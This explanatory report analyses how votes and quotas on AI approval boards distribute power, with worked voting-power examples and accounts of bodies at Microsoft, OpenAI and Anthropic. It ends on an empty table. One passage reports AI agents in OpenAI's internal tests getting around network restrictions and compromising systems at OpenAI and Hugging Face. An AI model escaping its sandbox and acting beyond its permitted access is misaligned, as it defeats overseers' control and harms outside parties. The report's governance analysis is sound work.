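# Who holds the deciding vote on multi-party boards that approve AI training and releases

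## What is an AI approval board, and what makes a member decisive?

An AI approval board is a body that must approve a developer's training or release of an AI model, or that can block either. These boards cover the most capable models, which the industry calls frontier models and only a few companies build. Some AI companies, governments and researchers have set up or proposed boards on which each member has one vote. A member with an equal vote can still vote for years without changing what happens to any model.

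### What comes up for a vote

A developer makes at least three separate decisions about a frontier model. It decides whether to start a training run, the long computation in which the model learns from data. Once the model works, the developer decides whether to let its own staff use it. The decision whether to release the model to the public usually comes last.

By the end of November 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had decided on its own to hold back at all three points. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed the main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment with human intentions. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model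 to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the other two decisions: Anthropic limited staff use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring, and it paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

Internal use is the easiest of the three to overlook. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define it as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Staff often work with versions that lack the usual refusals, and a company may let such a system edit its code or launch further training runs. Internal use doesn't produce the user reports, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors that soon follow a public release, so a regulator knows little beyond what the company chooses to disclose.

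A board that votes only on releases may vote too late. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts how AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions between May and July 2026. Without any release, the agents compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and of those of Hugging Face, an outside company. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose letting an outside supervisor stop training runs above a set amount of computing power, releases above a set level of capability, and the operation of autonomous agents outside a closed test environment.

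*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a gradual path to requiring approval for AI training. Companies would first notify the government of a planned training run, later submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, and might eventually need permission to proceed. Rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments already require permission.

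### Why share the decision

At most developers, the decision to go ahead rests largely with the chief executive. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed twelve companies and found that only three had a board-level risk committee. Rosenbacke and colleagues object that the organisation building a system cannot be the only judge of its safety. They write that outsiders at most laboratories can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything.

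Competition is another reason for such a board. A developer can slow only its own work, so one that stops alone may lose its place without making the world safer. A vote that bound several developers could change that. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people lose control of a model depends in part on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back". The essay also calls for legislation, and Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei would block the training or deployment of models whose capabilities pass certain thresholds without matching gains in safety.

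Governments have already intervened in AI releases without holding a seat on an approval board. In June 2026 OpenAI restricted its GPT-5.6 Sol model to customers approved by the Trump administration (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*), and Anthropic took two new models offline to comply with a government directive. OpenAI said it did not want this kind of process to become permanent. In *a blueprint for a federal framework*, however, it accepts that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately determine the rules. An approval board would formalize this kind of shared decision. OpenAI (2023) described a joint board with Microsoft that approved either company's deployment of highly capable models.

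But every added voter has its own interests. Lotz reports that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in that race. A competitor voting on whether another company loses six weeks therefore has an obvious stake in the outcome.

### Five seats and a motion

Suppose a board has five members: a developer, a rival developer, a government tester, an independent evaluator and a public-interest member. The developer has finished a model and moves that the board approve its release.

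Each member holds a *seat*, which carries one vote. A *party* is the company, government or group that one or more seats answer to. The example board starts with five seats and five parties. If a single ministry gained the power to appoint and dismiss both the government tester and the independent evaluator, the board would still have five seats but only four parties. Seats that always vote together form a *bloc*, whatever their reason for agreeing.

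The *quota* is the number of votes a motion needs to pass, which is three here. The *default* is what happens to the model if no motion passes. The default matters most when a board is slow or divided, and it is not necessarily the cautious option. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework under which CAISI, a US government body that tests AI, must evaluate a model before release. CAISI cannot block the release, and the developer may go ahead if CAISI misses its deadline. If CAISI has too few staff to finish the evaluation in time, the effect is therefore much the same as if it had tested the model and been satisfied.

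A *veto* is the ability of one member or party to stop a motion alone. No member of the example board has one when the quota is three, but every member would if the quota were five. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to the practice before a rocket launch, when each station answers in turn and a single "no-go" holds the rocket, even if the engineer who objects persuades no one else.

### When one vote changes the result

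A member is *pivotal* if changing only that member's vote would change the outcome. Suppose the developer, the rival and the government tester vote for release, and the evaluator and the public-interest member vote against. The motion passes 3 to 2. If any one of the three supporters had voted no, it would have failed 2 to 3, so each supporter is pivotal. Neither opponent is pivotal, because if one had switched, the motion would still have passed, 4 to 1.

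If the evaluator joins the supporters, the motion passes 4 to 1 and no single member is pivotal, because three supporters would remain if any one defected. *Voting Power* (Das and Rezek, 2018) makes the same point with eleven voters. If one supporter defects from an 8–3 majority, the motion still passes 7–4, but one defection from a 6–5 majority defeats it.

| Votes for and against release | Result with a quota of three | Pivotal members |
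|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | Passes | None |
| 4–1 | Passes | None |
| 3–2 | Passes | The three who voted for |
| 2–3 | Fails | The three who voted against |
| 1–4 | Fails | None |
| 0–5 | Fails | None |

In general, with a quota of *q* votes, a member who votes for the motion is pivotal when it gets exactly *q* votes, and a member who votes against is pivotal when it gets exactly *q* − 1. Who is pivotal at a given tally therefore depends on the quota. If the example board needed four votes, all four supporters would be pivotal in a 4–1 result. A 3–2 result would now fail, and the two opponents would be pivotal.

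A party that controls several members can be pivotal even when no single member is. In the earlier 4–1 vote for release, with a quota of three, no member could change the outcome alone. But if the ministry controls both the tester and the evaluator, who voted for release, it can switch both votes and turn 4–1 into 2–3.

Agreement between two members does not by itself have this effect. *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?* (Ingham and Kolodny, 2023) describes two newspapers that always report the same events. If one had kept silent about a scandal, the other might still have reported it. Another example is a man who prays for rain only on mornings when the forecast predicts it. Rain reliably follows his prayers, but he has no power over the weather. Similarly, a board member who guesses the result and votes with the expected winners could match every outcome without influencing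 any of them. To find out whether a vote mattered, one has to change that vote alone and keep the earlier history and the other votes the same.

### Approving a release and halting one

Requiring three votes to approve and requiring three votes to halt both amount to majority rule when all five members vote for or against, because one side must reach three. The two rules can give different results when a member abstains or a seat is empty, because both sides can then fall short of three.

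| For release | Against release | Abstaining or empty | If approval needs three votes | If halting needs three votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0 | Release | Release |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | No release | No release |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | No release | Release |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | No release | Release |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | No release | Release |

In the last row, opponents outnumber supporters, but the model is still released if halting needs three votes. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against release under the approval rule and a vote for release under the halting rule. Das and Rezek note that the standard measures of voting power allow only "yes" and "no" votes, so these measures don't capture the difference.

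Empty seats also shift power among the remaining members. If a five-member board needs three votes to approve a release and two seats are vacant, all three sitting members must agree, so each can veto the release. If the rule instead requires three votes for a halt, each can block one. With three vacancies, the board cannot approve anything under the first rule or halt anything under the second. Anyone who can delay an appointment can therefore affect the outcome without voting.

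### Power and luck

"Power" on a board can mean having a vote, being pivotal, or getting the outcome one wants. The political theorist Brian Barry separated the last two in 1980. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund 2005) sets out his definitions. Luck is an actor's chance of a favourable outcome without trying, and decisiveness is how much trying adds to that chance. Power is greater the more opposition an actor can overcome.

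An invented record of ten votes shows the difference. The independent evaluator always votes for release, and the public-interest member always votes against it. The other three members all vote for release seven times, split two to one in favour twice, and split two to one against once. With a quota of three votes, the board approves nine releases and rejects one.

The evaluator got its way nine times, but seven of those releases passed 4–1 and would have gone ahead even if it had voted no. It was pivotal in the two 3–2 votes. If "not trying" means casting the opposite vote, its luck was 0.7 and its decisiveness 0.2. The public-interest member got its way once and was pivotal that time, so its luck was zero and its decisiveness 0.1. The evaluator got its way more often because its colleagues agreed with it more often. The two seats are equally powerful in Barry's sense, because each can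 decide the result whenever exactly two of the other four members support release.

Arash Abizadeh thinks this understates the advantage of numbers. In Abizadeh's view, a vote for the winning side is partly effective even if that side would have won without it, and a member who can count on a like-minded majority has more power than one who cannot. Ingham and Kolodny answer with an example of five voters. With probability *p*, which is below one half, voters 1, 2 and 3 outvote voters 4 and 5. Otherwise, voter 1 loses to the other four. Voter 5 wins more often, but always with a vote to spare, while voter 1 is pivotal in every win. They show that voter 1 has more power than voter 5 once *p* exceeds 3/23, about 13%.

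Lukes and Haglund raise a different objection, to the political scientist Keith Dowding's claim that some groups are "systematically lucky", meaning that the structure of society gives them what they want without their having to act. They argue that chance alone cannot explain why the same people keep winning, and that powerful actors often shape other people's beliefs and options without deliberately trying to. The objection is persuasive when applied to an approval board. A developer that always wins because the evidence persuades everyone could fairly be called lucky, but if it always wins because it chose the other members or pays their salaries, their agreement is itself a product of power. Dowding offers a usable way to tell luck from power: only a powerful actor can respond when others challenge its interests.

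The five seats have equal power only under conditions that a real board may not meet. One party may control several seats, or choose who fills them. A member who writes the motion may shape the result before anyone votes, for example by choosing between "release now" and "release in six weeks with restrictions". Members may also trade favours or face threats, from inside the board or outside it. The developer usually knows far more about its model than the four people it asks for approval.

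## What do the rules of existing and proposed boards say?

The three existing bodies closest to the example board are a joint board of Microsoft and OpenAI, a committee of the nonprofit foundation that controls OpenAI, and Anthropic's board of directors. Only the Microsoft–OpenAI board clearly brings separate companies together to decide on releases. None of the three has a published rule that gives every member an equal vote on whether to release a model.

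According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a comparison of how AI companies manage risk, the companies' published safety frameworks sometimes don't make clear who has the authority to decide. The table covers the three existing bodies and two proposals.

| Body | More than one party? | Equal votes? | Power over models | If no motion passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
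| Microsoft–OpenAI Deployment Safety Board | Yes, two companies | Unknown | Approves deployments above a capability threshold | Apparently no deployment |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | No, one foundation | Unknown | Can halt a release; has an "effective approval right" on safety and security | Unclear |
| Anthropic's board of directors | Only within one company: shareholders and a trust elect directors | Not in a tie, under the charter before the share sale | No explicit mandate over ordinary releases | Unclear |
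| Standards body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Yes, at least three companies | Unknown | Would set standards; no known power to block a model | Apparently the developer decides |
| Board of a centralised project | Depends on who joins | Depends on the founding agreement | Would approve or stop training | Depends on the founding agreement |

### The joint board of Microsoft and OpenAI

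Microsoft and OpenAI established the processes of their Deployment Safety Board in 2021, before any law required such a review. Microsoft (2023) explained that the companies jointly defined capability thresholds. A model from either company that crosses one goes to the board before its first release or a later deployment, for example inside another product. GPT-4 was the first model to cross a threshold, and the board had reviewed several models by October 2023.

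OpenAI stated that the board focuses on deployment, not on earlier decisions such as whether to train a model of a certain size. The board also votes only after someone concludes that a model has crossed a threshold. The companies set the thresholds jointly, but their accounts do not make clear who decides whether a particular model has crossed one.

Staff from both companies prepare the documents that the board reviews. The documents record how the companies identified and reduced the risks, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Microsoft then runs a separate safety review of the finished product, so it can keep a model out of its own products even after the joint board has approved it.

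The word "approves" suggests that a model above the threshold is not released until the board agrees. The companies' 2023 accounts include no other voting rules, such as a quota or a procedure for a tie, and no list of members. It is unclear whether the board still operates.

Those details would determine who holds power on the board. Suppose each company's members vote as a bloc. If each company had three of six seats and a motion needed four votes, neither could release a qualifying model without the other's consent. If OpenAI instead had three of five seats and a motion needed three votes, it could approve its own releases, and Microsoft's two members could never change the result. Both arrangements would fit the description of a joint board on which every member has one vote.

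### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's committee began as an advisory body. The board of directors formed it in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive whose decisions it would examine.

In September 2024 OpenAI turned its Safety and Security Committee into an oversight committee without Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee could delay a release "along with the full board". This wording does not make clear whether the committee could do so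 alone.

Its powers became clearer in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal duty to pursue a stated public purpose. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the new company and appoints its directors. A memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) records the conditions on which the Attorney General agreed not to object to the change.

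Under the memorandum, the committee belongs to the foundation and can require safety measures, "up to and including halting the release of models", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The memorandum also requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues, including those that arise from the committee's decisions.

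#### Who sits on it

The memorandum bars the committee's chair from the company's board but lets the chair attend that board's meetings and receive the same information as its directors. It does not bar the other three members, and Fortune (2025) reported in November that they also sat on the OpenAI board. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law at Loyola Law School, sees a risk in this overlap: "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

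Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, also reviewed the reorganisation. The conditions in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gave the foundation a year to have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who did not sit on the company's board. The OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee in September 2026, which appears to meet that condition. Christiano, who founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, may observe the company's board meetings but not vote.

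If nobody has left since November 2025, the committee now has five members, as many as the example board. But all five are directors of the same foundation, so the committee has only one party. Christiano also advises CAISI, the government's testing body, but this does not give the government a seat. The foundation's announcement doesn't describe Christiano as a government representative, and Christiano's CAISI role excludes all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

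#### The chief executive decides first

*As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's procedure for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and Altman or a designee makes the decision. The committee can then block an approved release or impose conditions on it, but the memorandum gives it no power to release a model that Altman wants to hold back.

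The memorandum is less clear about what happens if the committee fails to decide. It promises the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, which suggests that a release cannot go ahead until the committee agrees. But it separately describes a power to halt releases, which suggests that a release goes ahead unless the committee objects.

The four-member committee of November 2025 could have split 2–2. If it needed three votes to act, a tie would have blocked a release that required its approval, but allowed a release that would go ahead unless the committee voted to halt it. A fifth member prevents a 2–2 tie when everyone votes, but a tie becomes possible again if one member is absent or recused.

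A contract between the foundation and the company probably specifies how many committee members must agree. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the reorganisation, has called on OpenAI to disclose the relevant wording and to release a September 2024 resolution in which the foundation's board defined the committee's authority. The memorandum refers to both documents but does not give the number.

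Not For Private Gain also asks how OpenAI interprets "safety and security", since the approval right covers only those matters. A broad reading could include training runs and internal use, because the committee oversees safety practices in both the development and the deployment of models. But the committee's explicit power to halt covers only releases. If the approval right is read just as narrowly, the committee might have had no vote on the internal tests from which OpenAI's agents broke out in mid-2026.

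The Preparedness Framework applies to models in internal use, and it calls for development to stop when a model reaches a critical level of capability in certain areas. But as Not For Private Gain pointed out in September 2026, OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025, so it did not reflect the new corporate structure or the committee's power to stop a deployment.

The foundation must notify California's attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority. This gives the attorney general time to object, but the memorandum does not expressly require consent. Because the other members of the foundation's board can propose to change what the committee votes on, they may have more influence over it than is apparent from its voting record.

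### Anthropic's directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has published more about who elects its directors than about what the directors decide. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of them. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security, and arrangements meant to insulate them from any financial interest in the company.

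Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, confirms that the Trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. It also states that a company organised by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. On a board of seven, the Trust therefore fills four seats and the founders control the election for the other three.

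In early October 2026, before the share sale, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described a slightly different board. Common shareholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president. Investors with preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi. The Trust's directors were Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, and its fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

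The charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie, provided that the chief executive was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. If the directors split according to who elected them, the Trust's side would win 4–3 with all seven seats filled, but with the one Trust seat empty the vote would be 3–3, and Amodei could break the tie in favour of the other side.

The casting vote also gave Amodei power when the directors divided along other lines. Each director had one ordinary vote, but whenever the other five split 3–2, Amodei's vote would settle the matter. If Amodei joined the three, they would win 4–2. If Amodei joined the two, the vote would be tied and Amodei would break the tie in their favor. The tie-break rule may have changed since then, because Anthropic became a publicly traded company on November 19.

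The directors in the four Trust seats answer to the Trust, but it is harder to establish who influences the Trust. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, and the founders helped choose the first trustees. In October 2026 neither the trust agreement nor a related voting agreement was public, and loops thought the voting agreement might oblige the Trust to appoint directors in certain ways. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. If so, those two groups could together end the Trust's majority on the board.

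#### Does the board vote on releases?

A majority of the directors has less power over releases if those decisions never come before the board. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas who discussed the prospectus with Stokel-Walker, did not recall "any explicit mandate" that management defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own set of safety commitments, makes an exception for some decisions to develop or deploy a model. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that both the board and the Trust must approve a decision that rests partly on the model's marginal risk, which is roughly the danger it adds to what other companies' models already pose. The details may differ now, because Anthropic has since revised the policy, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July.

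A check is especially useful for this exception, because a company in a race can justify almost any release by arguing that its rivals are already doing the same. The rule has people outside management judge that argument. Both bodies must approve, so each has a veto. But the second veto adds less protection than it would if the bodies were unrelated, because the Trust elects most of the board. The trustees can refuse approval themselves or replace directors who approve too readily.

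The board probably influences other releases indirectly. Directors can question the chief executive or, in an extreme case, appoint a new one. Anthropic must also notify the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The notice is presumably meant to give the Trust time to stop the transfer through its directors, according to loops. This works only if the directors agree with the trustees and act in time.

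### The standards body planned by three competitors

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are working on a body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, that would include several developers from the start. OpenAI confirmed the work on September 15, 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight.

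Google, OpenAI and Anthropic modeled their planned Standards Authority on FINRA, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies have not said what it could do to a developer that ignores the standards, and it would be an approval board only if it could block releases.

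The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a fuller account in Chinese by 李, adds that the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

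Even without a vote on individual models, the body could influence who faces scrutiny, because it would write the criteria for deciding which models need evaluation. The standards would probably not cover Meta and many developers of open-source models at first, but could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry worry that the standards could become a barrier to competitors, especially open-source developers, who had no part in writing them. A rule that requires expensive tests could favour the three founders whether or not it made models safer.

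The working group has not settled who may join. It is still debating whether the body should run tests itself or leave them to CAISI, which some in the group think has too few resources for the job. If the three founders had one vote each and a standard needed two, any two could impose a standard on the third, whose remaining protection would be to ignore it or leave.

The group's candidates for its leading posts suggest that a few people may fill roles that the example board keeps separate. According to 李, the group has considered Christiano as a scientific adviser, though it had not yet approached some of the people on its list. If appointed, Christiano would hold positions on OpenAI's safety committee, at the government's testing body as an adviser, and in the industry's standards organisation. Christiano could withdraw from particular decisions, but all three institutions would still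 draw on the same expert's judgement.

### A vote on training in a centralised project

These bodies' explicit powers mostly concern releases. Proposals to control training take different forms. In its 2023 statement, Microsoft supported a globally coordinated licensing system for developing and deploying highly capable models. Under licensing, companies would still train their own models, but a regulator would decide which companies may do so.

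A more far-reaching proposal is to move frontier training into one centralised project, shared by governments or companies that now compete, and give its board binding authority over each training run. Staff would need the board's permission to proceed. If the project did all frontier training, a refusal would stop everyone, so no member could object that the delay merely helped a competitor. That objection would return if powerful developers remained outside the project.

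The founders of such a project would have to decide how long an approval lasts. Suppose the example board governs the project with a quota of three, and a training run takes six months. Under one rule, the board approves the run at the start, and stopping it later takes a new motion. Under another, the approval expires every month, and continuing takes a new motion. If one member is absent after the first month and the others split 2–2, the run continues under the first rule and stops under the second, even though the members and the quota are the same.

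The founding agreement would also have to allocate the seats. Members could have equal votes, or weighted votes as in one proposal for an international project. Members that supply most of the chips or staff might demand more influence than their votes give them, and they could threaten to leave. If a government could withdraw its chips after losing a vote and train the model at home, the board's decisions would bind that government only while it chose to stay.

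## How is voting power measured when every member has one vote?

A member's voting power depends on how often they would be pivotal across many possible votes. A tally shows only who was pivotal in one vote, so measuring voting power requires an assumption about how the other members vote.

Members with different numbers of votes can have equal power. Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, describes a council whose three members hold 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes. Any two of them form a majority and none can pass a motion alone, so all three have the same power. A member can also have a vote but no power. From 1958 to 1972, Luxembourg's vote in what is now the Council of the European Union could never affect the result, as Petróczy recalls in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2026).

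When every member has one vote, the rules alone cannot give one member more power than another. But the members of a five-member board may all have a good deal of power or all have hardly any.

### How often a member is pivotal

The statistician Lionel Penrose proposed one of the two standard measures in 1946, and the lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1965. The calculation for one member covers every way the others could vote, which is 2ⁿ⁻¹ combinations on a board of *n* members. It counts the member's *swings*, the combinations in which that member's vote decides the outcome.

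Penrose–Banzhaf measure = number of swings ÷ 2ⁿ⁻¹

If a board has *n* members with one vote each and a motion needs *q* votes to pass, a member has a swing when exactly *q* − 1 of the others vote in favour. That happens in (*n* − 1)! ÷ [(*q* − 1)! (*n* − *q*)!] combinations of the others' votes, where *n*! means *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1, and 0! is 1.

For any member of the example board, the other four can vote in 16 ways. With a quota of three, a member is pivotal when the other four split 2–2, which happens in six of the 16 combinations, so the measure is 6/16, or 0.375. With a quota of four, the others must split 3–1 in favour, which gives 4/16, or 0.25. With a quota of five, all four must vote in favour, which gives 1/16, or 0.0625.

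*Banzhaf Power in Hierarchical Voting Games* (Randolph, Goktas and Greenwald, 2024) gives the general formula for voting power when members have equal votes under simple majority rule. It also points out that both sides can lose under a supermajority rule, as in a 3–2 vote with a quota of four.

The Penrose–Banzhaf measure equals a member's chance of being pivotal if the others vote independently and each is as likely to vote for as against. Napel shows that if all members vote this way, a member gets the outcome it voted for with probability one half plus half of its measure. A member with no power would therefore still get its way half the time. On the example board with a quota of three, the probability is 0.69 for each member.

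The extra 0.19 is what Brian Barry called decisiveness. Barry dismissed Banzhaf's index as a "gimmick", but Felsenthal and Machover (2000) point out in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power* that Barry's own measure is exactly half of Banzhaf's.

### Why every member's share is 1/*n*

Shapley and Shubik (1954) proposed the other standard measure in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*. In their model, members join a motion's supporters one at a time, and the member who completes the quota gets the credit for passing it. A member's Shapley–Shubik index is the proportion of all possible orders in which that member completes the quota.

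Five members can join in 120 orders. With a quota of three, the third to join is pivotal, and each member comes third in 24 of those orders, so each has an index of 1/5. With a quota of four, the fourth to join is pivotal, and each member also comes fourth in 24 orders, so the index is still 1/5. In general, with *n* equal members and a quota of *q*, the member in place *q* is pivotal. Each member occupies that place in (*n* − 1)! of the *n*! orders, so the index is 1/*n* whatever the quota.

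The usual formula, which also works for unequal votes, counts groups instead of orders. If a member has a swing when a particular group of *s* others is in favour, that swing counts for the probability that exactly those *s* members joined first and the member came next:

Shapley–Shubik index = sum of *s*!(*n* − *s* − 1)! ÷ *n*! over all the member's swings

On the example board, a member's swings add up to 1/5 whether the quota is three, four or five. The member has six swings at a quota of three, each counting for 1/30; four at a quota of four, each counting for 1/20; and one at a quota of five, counting for 1/5.

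Any index that treats members in identical positions alike (symmetry), and whose values add up to 1, gives each of *n* equal members a share of 1/*n*. Dividing each member's Penrose–Banzhaf measure by the sum for the whole board gives the same share, but Napel warns that the divided measure can no longer be interpreted as a probability.

Shares of voting power are more informative when two bodies must both approve a decision. Shapley and Shubik note that making it easier to block a decision within one body generally raises that body's share of the total power. Suppose a release needs the approval of two committees of three members each. If both decide by majority, each has half the power. If the first committee then requires unanimity, its share rises to 80%, because one of its members casts the deciding vote in 80% of the possible voting orders. Anthropic requires both its directors and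 its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve certain decisions, so the balance of power between them depends partly on how many votes each body requires.

### Powers to act, prevent and initiate

A member can hold one fifth of the voting power on a board that passes half its motions or on one that passes almost none. The sociologist James Coleman proposed measures that tell such boards apart. His *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968) distinguishes the power of the whole body to act from each member's power to prevent action and power to initiate it.

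The power to act of a board of n members is the proportion of all 2ⁿ voting combinations in which the motion passes. A member's power to prevent is the proportion of those passing combinations in which the member could have defeated the motion by switching to "no". The member's power to initiate is the proportion of failing combinations in which the member could have passed the motion by switching to "yes".

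| Example board | Quota of 3 | Quota of 4 | Quota of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each member's Shapley–Shubik share | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Each member's chance of being pivotal | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Chance that a motion passes | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Each member's power to prevent | 0.375 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Each member's power to initiate | 0.375 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

With a quota of four, six of the 32 possible combinations of votes pass a motion: one 5–0 vote and five 4–1 votes. In four of those six, a given member is one of exactly four supporters and could defeat the motion by switching to no, so its power to prevent is 4/6. In four of the 26 combinations that fail, the member could pass the motion by switching to yes, so its power to initiate is 4/26.

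*The use of Coleman's power indices to inform the choice of voting rule* (Leech, 2002) shows that the Penrose–Banzhaf measure is the harmonic mean of a member's power to block and power to initiate (the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals). All three are equal under simple majority rule, because half of all combinations pass. Under stricter rules, the gap between blocking and initiating power grows, but the single measure of 0.25 or 0.0625 does not show it.

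That gap matters because the five members want different things from the board. A government tester that cares mainly about stopping dangerous releases should prefer a quota of four to a quota of three, even though it would be pivotal less often. With a quota of four, it could defeat two thirds of the releases that would otherwise pass, up from three eighths. The developer would find it much harder to get a release approved. If the board were voting on whether to halt a model, the tester would need the power to initiate, which the higher quota would reduce.

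John Maynard Keynes saw this trade-off when Britain and the United States were designing the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in 1943. The Americans, who then had 33% of the votes, wanted major decisions to require four fifths, which would give them a veto. As Leech recounts, Keynes objected that the rule would reduce American power to obtain changes as much as it increased American power to block them. The Americans prevailed, and some important decisions now require 85% of the votes. Leech calculated that this threshold gives the United States total power to prevent, while all the other measures are close to zero for the IMF's five largest members, including the United States.

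Many writers on voting power insist on quotas above one half, so that two opposing groups cannot both win. Leech considers this "little more than a bad habit". A fire alarm is a counterexample, since any one person can raise it and nobody thinks the rule ambiguous. An approval board could similarly let any one of its five members halt a model. If every member voted by tossing a coin, 31 of the 32 possible combinations would halt the model. Each member's power to initiate a halt would be 1, and their power to prevent one would be 1/31.

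### Adding a fifth member

Suppose the example board starts with four members and needs three votes, and the public-interest member joins later. With four members, each is pivotal when exactly two of the other three vote in favour, which happens in three of eight combinations. After the fifth member joins, the board still needs three votes, so each member is pivotal when exactly two of the other four vote in favour, which happens in six of 16 combinations. Each member's chance of being pivotal is 0.375 on both the four-member and five-member boards.

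But the chance that a motion passes rises from 5/16, or 0.31, to 0.5. Each original member's power to prevent falls from 0.6 to 0.375, and its power to initiate rises from 0.27 to 0.375. An evaluator worried about hasty releases has therefore lost some protection, even though it is pivotal just as often. On the Shapley–Shubik index, each original member's share falls from a quarter to a fifth, as if the newcomer had taken some power from everyone.

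Each member's chance of being pivotal stayed at 0.375 only because of the particular board sizes and quota. Adding a sixth member while keeping the quota at three would reduce that chance to 0.31 and raise the chance of passing a motion to 0.66. If the founders had raised the quota to four when they added the fifth seat, the chance of being pivotal would have been 0.25 and the chance of passing a motion 0.19, both lower than on the original board of four.

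Adding members can therefore make a board more or less able to act, depending on whether and how the quota changes. Coleman found that the United Nations Security Council's original structure left it almost unable to act, and that its later enlargement reduced its power to act even further.

### When members do not vote like coins

All these probabilities are calculated for members who are as likely to reject a model as to approve it. But a board might approve most models if it sees only those their developers already consider safe. If each member votes for release with probability *p*, independently of the others, a member's chance of being pivotal is the number of swings multiplied by *p*^(*q* − 1) × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *q*).

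If each member independently votes yes with probability *p* = 0.9 and the quota is three, a member is pivotal only when the other four split 2–2, which has a probability of 6 × 0.9² × 0.1², or about 0.05. The chance of being pivotal rises to 0.29 with a quota of four and 0.66 with a quota of five. This reverses the order found under coin-flip voting. When nearly everyone votes yes, a motion usually passes under majority rule whatever one member does, but under unanimity that member's vote often decides the outcome.

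The quota that gives each member the best chance of being pivotal rises with *p*. It is three votes when *p* is below 0.6, four between 0.6 and 0.8, and five above 0.8. At *p* = 0.9, the board passes 99% of motions with a quota of three, 92% with four and 59% with five, so requiring unanimity is no longer close to a ban on releases.

The assumption that members vote independently is harder to defend than the assumption that each approves with probability one half. Members of an approval board read the same test results, and a frightening result would push several of them the same way. Suppose half of all models look safe and each member approves those with probability 0.9, while the other half look dangerous and each member approves those with probability 0.1. Each member still approves half of all models, but with a quota of three, each is pivotal in only 5% of votes.

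| How the members vote | Chance of being pivotal, quota of 3 | Quota of 4 | Quota of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
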